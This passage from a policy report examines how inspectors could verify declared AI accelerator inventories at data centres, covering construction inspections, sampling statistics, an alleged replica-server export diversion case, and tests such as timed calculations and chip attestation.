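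A laser scanner shows only what an inspector could see, so it can't replace a visit before the wall is closed. Ground-penetrating radar can find some buried structures, and the IAEA lists endoscopes as a way to detect hidden branches in pipes. Bean and colleagues also mention that the reference drawings are often locked up away from the area being inspected. Data centre operators guard their layouts too, so the rules would have to let inspectors carry the approved plans around the site.

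Inspections during construction help ensure that a facility's design doesn't make cheating easy, and they give inspectors an accurate plan for later visits (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The plan may matter more for accelerators, because inspectors need a complete list of the rooms to count them all.

Inspectors can also use early visits to prepare the building for monitoring. The IAEA advises designers to plan wall openings for its cables, provide dedicated circuits with backup power, and light the areas that its cameras will watch. It wants cabinets that only its own staff can normally open. The attachment points for seals should be part of the original structure, so that nobody can remove an attachment point without leaving a trace.

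In a data centre, the equivalent would be power meters on every feed, flow meters on the main pipes, camera positions at the doors and loading docks, and sealable cabinets for the recording equipment. An operator could add all of these later, but running new power and data cables through a finished building is expensive.

Nuclear regulators often miss this chance. Operators of major facilities in the European Union must submit preliminary design information at least 200 days before construction begins. But Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC (2022), observes that under the traditional approach, designers have usually settled most of the design before anyone considers what nuclear material control needs.

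### Baker and colleagues' proposal for data centres

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply the nuclear practice to AI. They divide the problem into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. An operator could do undeclared computing on a declared cluster, on a hidden cluster inside a known data centre, or at a secret site. Inspecting a data centre's design and construction would make it harder to hide a cluster there by building a room that is not on the plans.

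Baker and colleagues give the idea one short paragraph and class it as supplementary, along with satellite images, financial audits and cameras. They consider supplementary methods either too limited to complete any part of the task alone or clearly possible to evade, even when inspectors apply them well. Their main methods are security features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

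The low ranking seems right, because an operator with no hidden rooms can still break the rules in the declared halls, and a state can build somewhere else. But Baker and colleagues point out that evading a weak method can expose a cheat to a stronger one. Their example is a data centre built underwater to avoid satellites, which would probably require hiring one of the few companies that can do it. Building a hidden room on a declared site also requires people to dig the trench, lay the pipes and connect the chillers. If an inspector might turn up at any stage, more of those people have to know what to conceal, and any of them could report it.

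### Accelerators arrive late

The main limit on hold points is that accelerators arrive at fit-out, after inspectors have approved the foundations, trenches and most of the walls, and the builder has covered them. The builder can pass all those inspections honestly, and the operator can then install any hardware in the halls. Construction inspections can therefore support a claim about the site's capacity, but they add very little to a claim about what hardware is installed.

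Some projects also skip most of the construction. xAI put Colossus, its Memphis data centre, into an existing factory and had it running in 122 days. Nvidia, which supplied the accelerators, said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Any inspectors who approved the factory's floors and walls years earlier had no reason to look for hidden data halls.

Existing timetables would be too slow for a project like this. The 12 weeks that England's regulator has to decide on plans for a higher-risk building would have taken up 84 of the 122 days. The 200 days' notice that the European Union requires for nuclear facilities is longer than the whole project. Ten hold points in a row, each delaying work by two working days, would take longer than the 19 days from first rack to training. An authority that wanted hold points at fit-out would probably have to keep inspectors on site throughout,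 or let work continue in one hall while they checked another.

If an operator converts an ordinary factory into a large AI data centre, inspectors can still use hold points to check the new transformers, pipes and cables. The operator has to install these because the factory has far less power and cooling than the data centre needs. For the old part of the building, inspectors have to compare measurements and look for signs of alteration, as the IAEA does when a state with existing plants first accepts its inspections.

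The IAEA's approach to essential equipment could help with timing. For each plant, the agency lists the equipment the plant can't operate without. From the day that equipment arrives until inspectors verify that it has been removed or disabled, the agency treats the plant as capable of operating. A data centre's list might include its transformers, chillers and main network switches. The authority could then treat a hall as capable of running accelerators before the first rack arrived, whatever the operator said about its plans.

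### The Harmon tower

A subcontractor wrongly installed reinforcing steel on 15 floors of the Harmon, a hotel tower in the $8.5 billion CityCenter development in Las Vegas. Converse Consultants, a private firm, inspected the steel for the owner, MGM Mirage. Between March and July 2008, the firm issued 62 daily reports stating that steel in the beams was properly installed.

A county hearing officer found in July 2009 that two Converse inspectors had falsified the 62 reports, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Company that missed CityCenter flaws might face suspension* (2009). The inspectors had reported problems on some other levels but no structural steel problems on floors 5 to 20. The hearing officer concluded that individual mistakes couldn't explain this and that the inspectors must not have been inspecting the steel thoroughly. He also blamed their superiors for poor training and supervision.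 One inspector had told the county that he had never read construction plans before this job.

Converse disputed the findings but later agreed to a six-month ban on seeking new work in the area, as ENR's *Las Vegas high rise problem snares California inspector* reported. County inspectors had also missed the defects. An employee of the tower's structural engineer noticed them while walking the site in July 2008, when much of the steel was already under concrete, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *How did tower flaws persist* (2009). MGM Mirage cut the planned height from 49 storeys to 28, and the unfinished tower was eventually demolished. The county also ordered MGM Mirage to have another expert recheck Converse's other work at CityCenter, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM-Mirage ordered to recheck inspections at CityCenter*.

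The City of Las Vegas' *Special Inspection Procedures* tries to make special inspectors independent by requiring the owner to hire and pay them and expressly ruling out the contractor. This protects an owner from a careless builder. MGM Mirage, the owner, had good reason to want sound steel, and the inspections still failed. A data centre's operator may have something to hide, and an inspector whom the operator chose and paid would then provide even less assurance.

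Random second inspections might have stopped the problem much earlier. If each report had a 5% chance of a second check before the concrete went in, the chance of checking at least one of the 62 false reports would have been

$$1 - 0.95^{62} \approx 0.96$$

That calculation assumes the second inspector would notice bad steel. The county's own inspectors missed it, so more frequent visits would not have been enough without better training.

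### Building control at Grenfell

Before the Grenfell fire, builders refurbished the tower with combustible cladding panels and insulation, and the borough council's building control department checked the work. The inquiry's final report, published on 4 September 2024, found that the department failed to recognise how combustible these materials were, according to a summary by the law firm Beale & Co. The department also failed to scrutinise the design properly or satisfy itself that the finished work would comply with the rules. The department's surveyor conceded at the inquiry that he had perhaps read no further than page one of the panels' certificate, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector fell below the standards of a competent surveyor*.

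Reading the whole certificate might not have been enough. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that dishonest marketing was part of the problem. It also found that two certifying bodies made the problem worse by failing to examine the information they received with enough care, rigour or independence. A surveyor who trusted their certificates was relying indirectly on what the sellers had told the certifiers.

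Virginia's building officials can accept factory labels in place of an inspection report, but relying on such labels is risky. An accelerator would arrive with a label, a serial number and shipping records. If an inspector only compares these with one another, a consistent set of false records will pass. To catch false records, someone independent of the seller has to compare a sample of the records with the hardware.

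A public inspector may not be independent either. At Grenfell, the council owned the tower and its own department checked the refurbishment. However, Beale & Co report evidence that the department could be difficult about work that didn't comply exactly with official guidance. A government that inspects data centres it owns, or has promised to investors, would face a similar conflict of interest.

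Competition for customers can create another conflict of interest. Developers in England could generally choose between the council's inspectors and private ones, which gave both a reason to keep developers happy. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel review this competition and consider a single national body, according to RICS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report reform recommendations*. For accelerators, it would be safer for the authority to assign inspectors and pay them from a fee that every operator owes, whatever the inspection finds.

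The authority could also insist on evidence that someone else can check later. The Harmon inspectors reported that they had verified the steel, but after the pour nobody could confirm this without breaking into the concrete. The IAEA's own photographs of open work can be compared with the drawings years later. A data centre inspector could take dated photographs and measurements of every open trench, wall opening and conduit before letting the builder continue. Photographs can mislead if an inspector takes them in the wrong place or leaves something out, so a second inspector should still visit some of the work before the builder covers it.

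## How many accelerators must an inspector examine to trust the declared number?

Technicians install accelerators after the building work, so photographs taken during construction cannot verify them. An inspector must enter the finished halls and compare the hardware with the operator's declared inventory. At a site with 100,000 declared accelerators, checking a random sample of about 300 will probably catch an operator who has secretly sold 1,000 of them. To be equally likely to catch an operator who has sold only ten, the inspector must check about 26,000. A sample drawn from the inventory cannot reveal accelerators that the operator never declared.

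### The inventory check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the most detailed procedure, written for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls. Before the visit, the company sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample. They photograph what they checked, with the time and location attached, and report any discrepancies.

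The operator has to hand over the list before the inspector draws the sample of positions to check, and must not be able to change it afterwards. The inspector should draw the sample at the last moment, because an operator who learned the positions a day early would need only 300 genuine accelerators, which staff could move into place overnight.

At each chosen position, a technician opens the server. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, the 72 accelerators sit in 18 trays of four, so the technician shuts down one tray, disconnects its coolant and slides it out. The inspector then compares the accelerator's serial number with the one on the list. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where an inspector can read it both physically and electronically. Someone could copy a valid number onto a replica, so the inspector also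 needs a way to recognise fake hardware. Finally, the inspector searches the rest of the site for accelerators that are not on the list.

BIS could not run this check everywhere today because it often has no current list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not what is on the site now. Only some approved foreign data centres, known as Data Center Validated End Users, have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

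An out-of-date list also causes false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace 225 in six months. If the operator hadn't updated the list during those months, a sample of 299 would have about an even chance of including at least one mismatch caused by a routine replacement. The rules would therefore need to require prompt updates and let the operator explain a mismatch with repair records.

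### How large a sample

Suppose the list has $N$ entries and $D$ of them are false, meaning that the accelerator is absent or isn't the one on the list. A single random pick misses the false entries with probability $1 - D/N$. If the sample is small compared with the site, the odds hardly change from one pick to the next. The chance that $n$ picks all miss is then about

$$\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)^n$$

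If 1,000 of 100,000 entries are false, each random pick has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 299 picks all miss is just under 5%, so a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. The size of the site hardly matters if the share of false entries stays the same, so a site with a million accelerators and 10,000 false entries also needs a sample of 299.

With only ten false entries, the sample has to be so large that each pick noticeably changes the odds for the next. It is then easier to work from the false entries. Each one escapes the sample with probability $1 - n/N$, and all of them escape with a probability of about $(1 - n/N)^D$. Setting this to 5% gives

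$$n \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/D}\right)$$

which is about 25,900 when $D$ is 10. The simpler formula would have given almost 30,000. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, give the exact version, the hypergeometric distribution. Under it, the chance of missing every false entry is the number of possible samples with no false entries, divided by the number of all possible samples:

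$$\binom{N-D}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For nuclear inspections, the IAEA also derives its sample sizes from an approximation of the exact formula, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection at a site with 100,000 accelerators, and the inspection time at ten minutes per accelerator. The time is based on a working paper by the American think tank CNAS, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). CNAS expects inspection staff to need less than ten minutes for a chip that its owner has already removed and posted to them. Opening servers in a running hall would take longer.

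| False entries | Sample needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 490 hours |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 4,300 hours |
| 1 | 95,000 | 15,800 hours |

A sample can't confirm that the declared number is exactly right. If the inspector checks 299 accelerators and finds nothing wrong, it is unlikely that 1,000 or more are missing, but still quite possible that 200 are.

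How much a few missing accelerators matter depends on the rule being enforced. At the speeds used earlier for Nvidia's 2022 generation, 1,000 accelerators would take nearly ten months to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and ten would take about 80 years. An inspector enforcing a limit on training can therefore ignore ten missing accelerators. An export control official might still care about them, because ten from each of several hundred sites would make up a large cluster.

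### Whole racks

Saving time by checking every accelerator in just a few racks works badly if the operator has concentrated the false entries. With 72 accelerators to a rack, the site has 1,389 racks, and 1,000 false entries would fill 14 of them. An inspector who opens five racks at random checks 360 accelerators, more than the 299 in the table, but has only about a 5% chance of opening a rack that contains false entries.

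The inspector has to sample about 270 racks to have a 95% chance of finding a false one, according to the large-sample formula with racks in place of accelerators. Checking one accelerator per rack is enough to expose a rack in which all 72 are false, so the inspector doesn't need to check all 19,000 or so in the sample. If the inspector instead drew 299 accelerators one at a time from the whole site, they would come from about 270 different racks anyway.

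Checking one accelerator in each of 299 racks gives the inspector at least a 95% chance of finding a false entry, whether the operator scattered the false entries or concentrated them. The burden of a visit therefore depends more on how many racks technicians must interrupt than on how many serial numbers the inspector reads.

### If the inspector might not notice

So far the inspector has recognised every false accelerator in the sample. Bevill and colleagues split detection into two parts, selecting a false item and then identifying it. If the inspector's test exposes a false accelerator with probability $s$, the chance of missing them all becomes

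$$\left(1 - \frac{sD}{N}\right)^n$$

At $s = 0.5$, the required sample rises from 299 to 598, and at $s = 0.1$ it rises to about 3,000. At $s = 0$ no sample is large enough, which would be the case if the inspector only read labels and the operator had put the right label on every replica.

This formula assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of catching each false accelerator examined, which is reasonable if misses come from tiredness or haste. It is much too optimistic if all 1,000 replicas are of the same kind, because if one passes a test, the rest probably will too. If there is a 50% chance that the test works on the kind of replica the operator chose, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50%, even if the inspector examines all 100,000 accelerators. Bevill and colleagues note that their own formula similarly assumes purely random errors. Against a well-prepared operator,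 adding a different kind of test is likely to help more than doubling the sample.

A weak test also requires especially many repeat checks when there is very little to find. If only one entry is false and $s$ is 0.5, checking every accelerator once gives a 50% chance of detection, and the inspector would have to check them all five times to reach 95%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) shows a similar effect in its estimates of how many visits inspectors would need to find small groups of chips hidden in other buildings. For a training run of $10^{25}$ operations on groups of 16 chips, halving the chance that a visit succeeds doubles the visits needed, from 24,112 to 48,224 a year. For groups of 2,048, the number rises more than fourfold, from 329 to 1,525, because the run needs so few groups of that size that inspectors have to revisit places.

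### Accelerators that are not on the list

An operator can cheat by having fewer accelerators than it declared or by having more. Export control officials worry mostly about missing ones, which may have gone to a banned buyer. A limit on computing power instead gives the operator a reason to have extra accelerators and leave them off the list. Checking a random sample from the list, which Scher and Thiergart also propose for declared sites, can reveal missing accelerators but not undeclared ones.

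Financial auditors have the same problem with stock in a warehouse. They pick entries from the books and look for the goods, then pick goods from the shelves and look for them in the books. Baker describes two similar but separate inspections for a data centre. In the search for undeclared chips, inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, check the identifiers of some of them, and look through the areas that supposedly have none. Other inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips from a room awaiting inspection to one already inspected.

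The sampling formulas still work here if the inspector draws from a complete list of places instead of a list of accelerators. For example, an operator might say that 611 of the 2,000 racks in its halls hold only storage and ordinary servers. If 14 of those 611 are really full of accelerators, about 1,000 in total, opening about 117 gives a 95% chance of finding one of them. The accelerators would be easier to find if they were spread more thinly, provided the inspector looks at every server in each rack. With one eight-accelerator server per rack, they would occupy 125 of the 611 racks, and opening 14 racks would give the same chance.

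A sample cannot include a room that is missing from the plans, so these figures depend on the drawings and photographs from construction. They also exclude crates, storerooms and lorries, which have no marked positions to sample, so inspectors have to search them.

Some cheaper substitutes for a visit cannot detect extra accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, in which BIS picks serial numbers and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. But an owner with 1,000 undeclared accelerators could comply with every request, because BIS would never ask for a serial number it didn't know about.

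### Warheads and uranium

Arms inspectors counted far fewer objects under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The warhead total included every warhead actually on deployed missiles, but each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry.

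Earlier rules made the count less accurate. Under START I, the United States reported over 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Estimating the number of accelerators from a building's power supply has a similar weakness, because it gives the number a site could run. Inspectors need to open some racks to learn how many are installed.

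New START's inspections were much too few to catch small violations by chance. Wasil and colleagues cite its 18 inspections a year as a precedent for data centres. Even if each inspection had examined one of the 700 missiles and bombers, and 2% of those had broken the rules, inspectors would have had only a 30% chance of finding a violation in a year. The treaty also relied on data exchanges and satellites, and missile silos and submarine bases are hard to hide. Accelerators are small and easy to move, so a data centre inspector would have to rely more on the sample. New START expired in February 2026, as *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses, and nothing had replaced it by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

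Nuclear material accounting is closer to what a data centre would need. Nuclear Engineering International describes how IAEA inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies and containers of powder, and make their own measurements to check the state's accounts. They have to measure because a cheat can take a little uranium from many containers without emptying any.

Bevill and colleagues work through the example of an invented but realistic enrichment plant. For one group of 500 uranium cylinders, the inspectors take 25 crude measurements, 12 better ones and 7 very precise ones. The crude instrument has a typical error of 15%, and the inspectors flag a cylinder only if it reads at least three times that error, or 45%, below its declared content. By their formula, a cylinder that is 20% short has only about a 2% chance of failing the crude test, but would almost certainly fail either of the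 other two.

A data centre inspector could copy this pattern by reading many serial numbers, opening fewer servers and testing a handful of accelerators thoroughly. Accelerators are simpler to count than uranium because nobody can remove a fifth of one and leave the rest working normally. But nuclear inspectors can calculate their chance of identifying a short cylinder from their instrument's known error, whereas any value of $s$ for replica accelerators is so far mostly a guess.

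### Inspectors and money

Published estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to check differ enormously, mainly because they are based on detecting violations of different sizes. As a rule of thumb, a 90% chance of detecting a violation takes about $2.3 \times N/D$ checks, where $N$ is the total number of chips and $D$ is the number in violation.

| Estimate | Chips in existence | Violation to catch | Chips to check each year |
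|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1 million | 10,000 smuggled within six months | about 460 |
| Baker | 2.5 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 used for a year | 580,000 to 58,000 |
| Shavit | 10 million | One training run of $10^{25}$ operations | about 232,000 |

Baker deliberately chose a high figure of 2.5 billion chips. With Shavit's figure of 10 million chips, 10,000 of them used in the violation, Baker's formula gives only about 2,300 checks a year. Shavit's estimate is a hundred times higher because it is based on fast future chips, about 105 of which could complete the training run in a year. The scheme also depends on chips that record their own activity for inspectors to read.

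Baker compares this work with that of the IAEA, which checks about 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's estimate, examines another 140,000 items. The upper figure of 580,000 chips is about three and a half times that combined total. Baker estimates the lost production at no more than 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker calls these "back-of-the-envelope calculations", but they make it hard to argue that catching large violations would cost too much.

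CNAS estimates that a programme in which owners post chips to American trade offices would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. The figures are close because nearly all the money goes on staff and equipment needed in either case. However, CNAS says that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, and its sample is only large enough to catch smuggling of 10,000. Catching 100 out of a million within six months would take about 45,500 checks a year, about 50% more than the 30,000 the programme could handle.

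Visiting sites could be cheaper still, according to Aarne and Grunewald in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. They propose that private auditors make about 70 visits a month for every million chips, with more visits to larger sites. They estimate that this would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, for about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 for each of 840 visits. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, so it could hardly take on the work with its present staff.

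Hiring enough inspectors should be manageable. Shavit assumes that one person can check 1,000 chips a year, so 232,000 checks would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. That pay gap would make it harder to recruit people to judge what a model can do, but matching serial numbers requires careful technicians, who are much easier to hire.

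The operator would also lose some computing time. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. A sample of 299 would therefore use up 29,900 accelerator-days, or about $1.4 million if each accelerator earns $2 an hour. A site with 100,000 accelerators would earn about $1.75 billion a year at that price, so one such inspection a year would cost less than 0.1% of its revenue.

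## How can an inspector tell working accelerators from replicas or relabelled ones?

Even with a perfect random sample, an inspector who only reads labels can miss every replica if the replicas carry the labels of genuine accelerators. American prosecutors have described an attempt to exploit this weakness, and their case is the closest thing so far to a real test of visual inspection for AI hardware.

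### The replica servers

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men of sending restricted AI servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

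When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the hardware, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and some of those were used again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the second visit, the defendant Ting-Wei Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, then packed the replicas in the manufacturer's own boxes while surveillance cameras recorded them.

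Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027. The charges against the other two men remain unproven. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in its Taiwan office, has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

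This case is much stronger evidence against inspection by photograph than against inspection in person. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the auditor was allegedly off site in August, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent photographs and videos of the replicas. The Commerce Department sent an officer, to whom Sun allegedly made false statements, but public accounts do not make clear whether the replicas fooled that officer, so it is hard to judge how well a careful inspector would have done.

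The diversion seems to have been discovered some other way. BIS, the American export control bureau, told Super Micro after the August audit that Company-1 was sending its orders to China. TechRadar doesn't explain how the bureau knew. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) lists the bureau's usual sources as trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. BIS also froze shipments to Company-1, and the freeze was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment (Quartz, 2026).

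Replicas were a plausible trick partly because the servers were supposed to be in storage, where nobody expects a server to be warm or respond to a message. But a buyer loses a lot of money by leaving $2.5 billion of servers in boxes. At a guessed price of $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, that is about 8,300 servers, which would need about 93 megawatts to run at the 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator used earlier. The indictment also accuses Chang of helping to produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre capacity, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Transformers and chillers are much harder to fake than a boxed server, and an inspector could have asked to see them at the addresses on those leases.

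An inspector would have needed to check only a few servers. If nine in ten boxes held replicas, an inspector who picked three at random and tried to start them would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that didn't work.

### From the sticker to the laboratory

Inspectors can use more reliable tests than reading labels, but each takes more time or requires more access. The times and prices below are rough guesses for a server with eight accelerators.

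| Test | What a pass shows | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Someone attached the expected number | Under a minute | The aisle or warehouse |
| Open the server | The parts look right | 10 to 30 minutes, with the server off | A technician and permission to open it |
| Start it and read the electronic serial numbers | The electronics work and give the expected identity | Up to an hour if it was off | Power and control of the software |
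| Run a timed calculation | The hardware is at least as fast as claimed | A few more minutes | The same, with the network unplugged |
| Request attestation | The secret key of a genuine chip signed the answer | Seconds once it is running | A data connection and the maker's certificates |
| Examine a chip in a laboratory | The silicon matches the genuine design | Weeks, and often the chip itself, at perhaps $30,000 | The right to take hardware away |

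**Labels.** An inspector who looks up a serial number in the maker's records will catch an invented number but miss one copied from a real device. Copies become visible if the same number turns up in two places, so a label check is worth more when one authority holds the results from every site. Stickers that tear when peeled would make it harder to remove a label with a hair dryer and put it on another machine. The maker's boxes and paperwork offer little assurance if some of its own staff are involved in the deception. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over exports of AI servers to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

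**Opening the server.** An inspector can start by weighing the server, which takes little effort. Nvidia's DGX H100 weighs about 130 kilograms, so a pallet scale would reveal an empty shell, unless someone had added scrap metal. With the lid off, the inspector can check the boards, connectors and power supplies, but the accelerators are still covered by heat sinks or cooling plates. If a technician removes a heat sink or plate, the package is visible and some differences between models are easy to see. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has two large pieces of silicon side by side, while an H100 has one. However, a dead accelerator looks much the same as a working one. The technician also has to replace the heat-conducting paste afterwards and might damage the chip, so operators will resist this for more than a few accelerators.

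Starting an accelerator would have exposed the replicas in the indictment, which prosecutors describe as non-working. In a running hall, the operator can read the electronic serial numbers of 10,000 accelerators over the network in minutes without interrupting any work. But the inspector is then trusting the operator's software, which could print any list. Restarting a sampled server from the inspector's own drive is safer, though altered firmware (the low-level code on the device) could still report false information. Sellers of second-hand graphics cards have for years changed the firmware so that an old card reports the name of a newer one. Data centre accelerators normally accept only firmware signed by the maker, which makes this considerably harder.

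### A timed calculation

Relabelling a chip doesn't make it faster, so an inspector can test an accelerator by giving it a calculation that only the claimed model could finish in time. The inspector chooses the input on the spot so that nobody can prepare the answer.

Multiplying large tables of numbers, known as matrices, works well because it is what accelerators are built for. The product of two square matrices with $n$ rows takes about $2n^3$ operations. With $n = 50{,}000$, a hundred such products take

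$$100 \times 2 \times 50{,}000^3 = 2.5 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. The inspector sends a random number, which the accelerator expands into the matrices, and it sends back a short summary of the results. The inspector compares this with an answer worked out beforehand on a trusted accelerator of the same model. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Peak speed (operations per second) | Memory | Shortest possible time |
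|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (a slower model for the Chinese market) | $0.15 \times 10^{15}$ | 96 GB | about 170 seconds |
| A100 (2020) | $0.31 \times 10^{15}$ | 80 GB | 80 seconds |
| H100 | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 80 GB | 25 seconds |
| H200 | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 141 GB | 25 seconds |
| B200 | $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ | 180 GB | 11 seconds |

An H100 running at 70% of its peak speed finishes the calculation in about 36 seconds, comfortably within a 50-second limit. An A100 labelled as an H100 would miss that limit even if it ran faster than it can in practice. Speed alone can't distinguish an H100 from an H200, so the calculation must also fill more than 80 gigabytes of memory, which would force an H100 to keep fetching data from somewhere slower.

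A slower accelerator might pass the test if others share the work. Three A100s together are almost as fast as one H100, so the inspector should test every accelerator in the server at once, so that none is free to help another. The server could also send the problem to a real H100 in another building. The random number and the summary are so short that sending them would add only a fraction of a second, so the inspector has to unplug the network cables and look for a hidden radio link.

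More basically, the test only works against an operator who overstates a chip's performance, because a fast chip can be deliberately slowed down. This hardly matters under export controls, where a cheating operator wants an old or broken chip to pass for a new one that has gone elsewhere. But a limit on computing power gives operators a reason to understate performance. An operator with B200s might label them as H100s to hide more than half the site's capacity, and could slow them down during the test. To detect this, the inspector would have to look under a cooling plate or obtain proof of identity from the chip.

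### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed electronic statement by a chip about its identity or the software it has loaded. The signature works much like the one on a bank card's chip, with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. Details vary between makers, but the usual steps are these:

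1. At the factory, the maker gives each chip its own secret key. It also issues a certificate linking the public key to that chip, and signs the certificate with a key of its own.
2. When the chip starts, built-in circuits compute a fingerprint of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip combines the random number with the fingerprint, signs them together and returns the result with its certificate.
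5. The inspector checks the maker's signature on the certificate and the chip's signature on the answer. The random number must match, the fingerprint must be one the maker has approved, and the maker must not have cancelled the certificate.

If $r$ is the random number, $m$ the fingerprint and $k$ the secret key, the chip returns

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(r, m)$$

The random number prevents a replica from replaying a real chip's earlier response. The fingerprint stops an operator from loading firmware that misreports the chip's model in a response signed with its genuine key.

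All of this depends on $k$ staying inside the chip. Anyone who copied it could put it in a cheap computer, which could produce valid signatures for an accelerator that had left the country months before. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, in one case by disturbing the voltage at the right moment. A single stolen key does limited damage because it identifies only one accelerator, so faking 1,000 accelerators takes 1,000 keys. An inspector who saw the same identity twice at the same moment would also know something was wrong. A flaw that let people extract the key from any chip of a given model would be far worse. So would a leak of the maker's signing key, which would let a thief certify any number of chips that don't exist.

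A cheat may not need to steal anything, because a replica with a small network card could forward the inspector's random number to the real accelerator in China and return its valid signature. This would prove that a genuine chip had answered, but not that it was the one in the box. An inspector on site can again prevent this by isolating the server before sending the number. An inspector working remotely can't isolate the server and has to time the answer instead.

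### Examining a chip in the laboratory

Attestation also requires trusting the chip's maker. An American inspector might accept Nvidia's certificates, but a Chinese inspector enforcing a treaty probably would not, and the American would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. A laboratory can check the hardware without relying on the maker's keys. Technicians X-ray the package, remove the casing with acid or by grinding, photograph the silicon under a microscope and compare it with a known example.

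The comparison could catch a relabelled model or an empty package. It would probably miss a small deliberate change to the circuits, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and no inspectorate could check them all. The inspector also needs a sealed container for the chip and a record of everyone who handles it, or the operator could swap the chip in transit.

Few accelerators would undergo destructive laboratory examination, but the results would help inspectors estimate how far to trust the cheaper tests. Suppose a laboratory examines 30 accelerators, drawn at random from those that passed attestation, and finds them all genuine. If a tenth of the passes were false, the chance of drawing 30 genuine accelerators would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so the inspector could be fairly confident that fewer than one pass in ten is false. At $30,000 each, destroying the 30 chips would cost $900,000.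 An authority might accept that cost once for a new model, but probably not at every site.

### Identity and location from a distance

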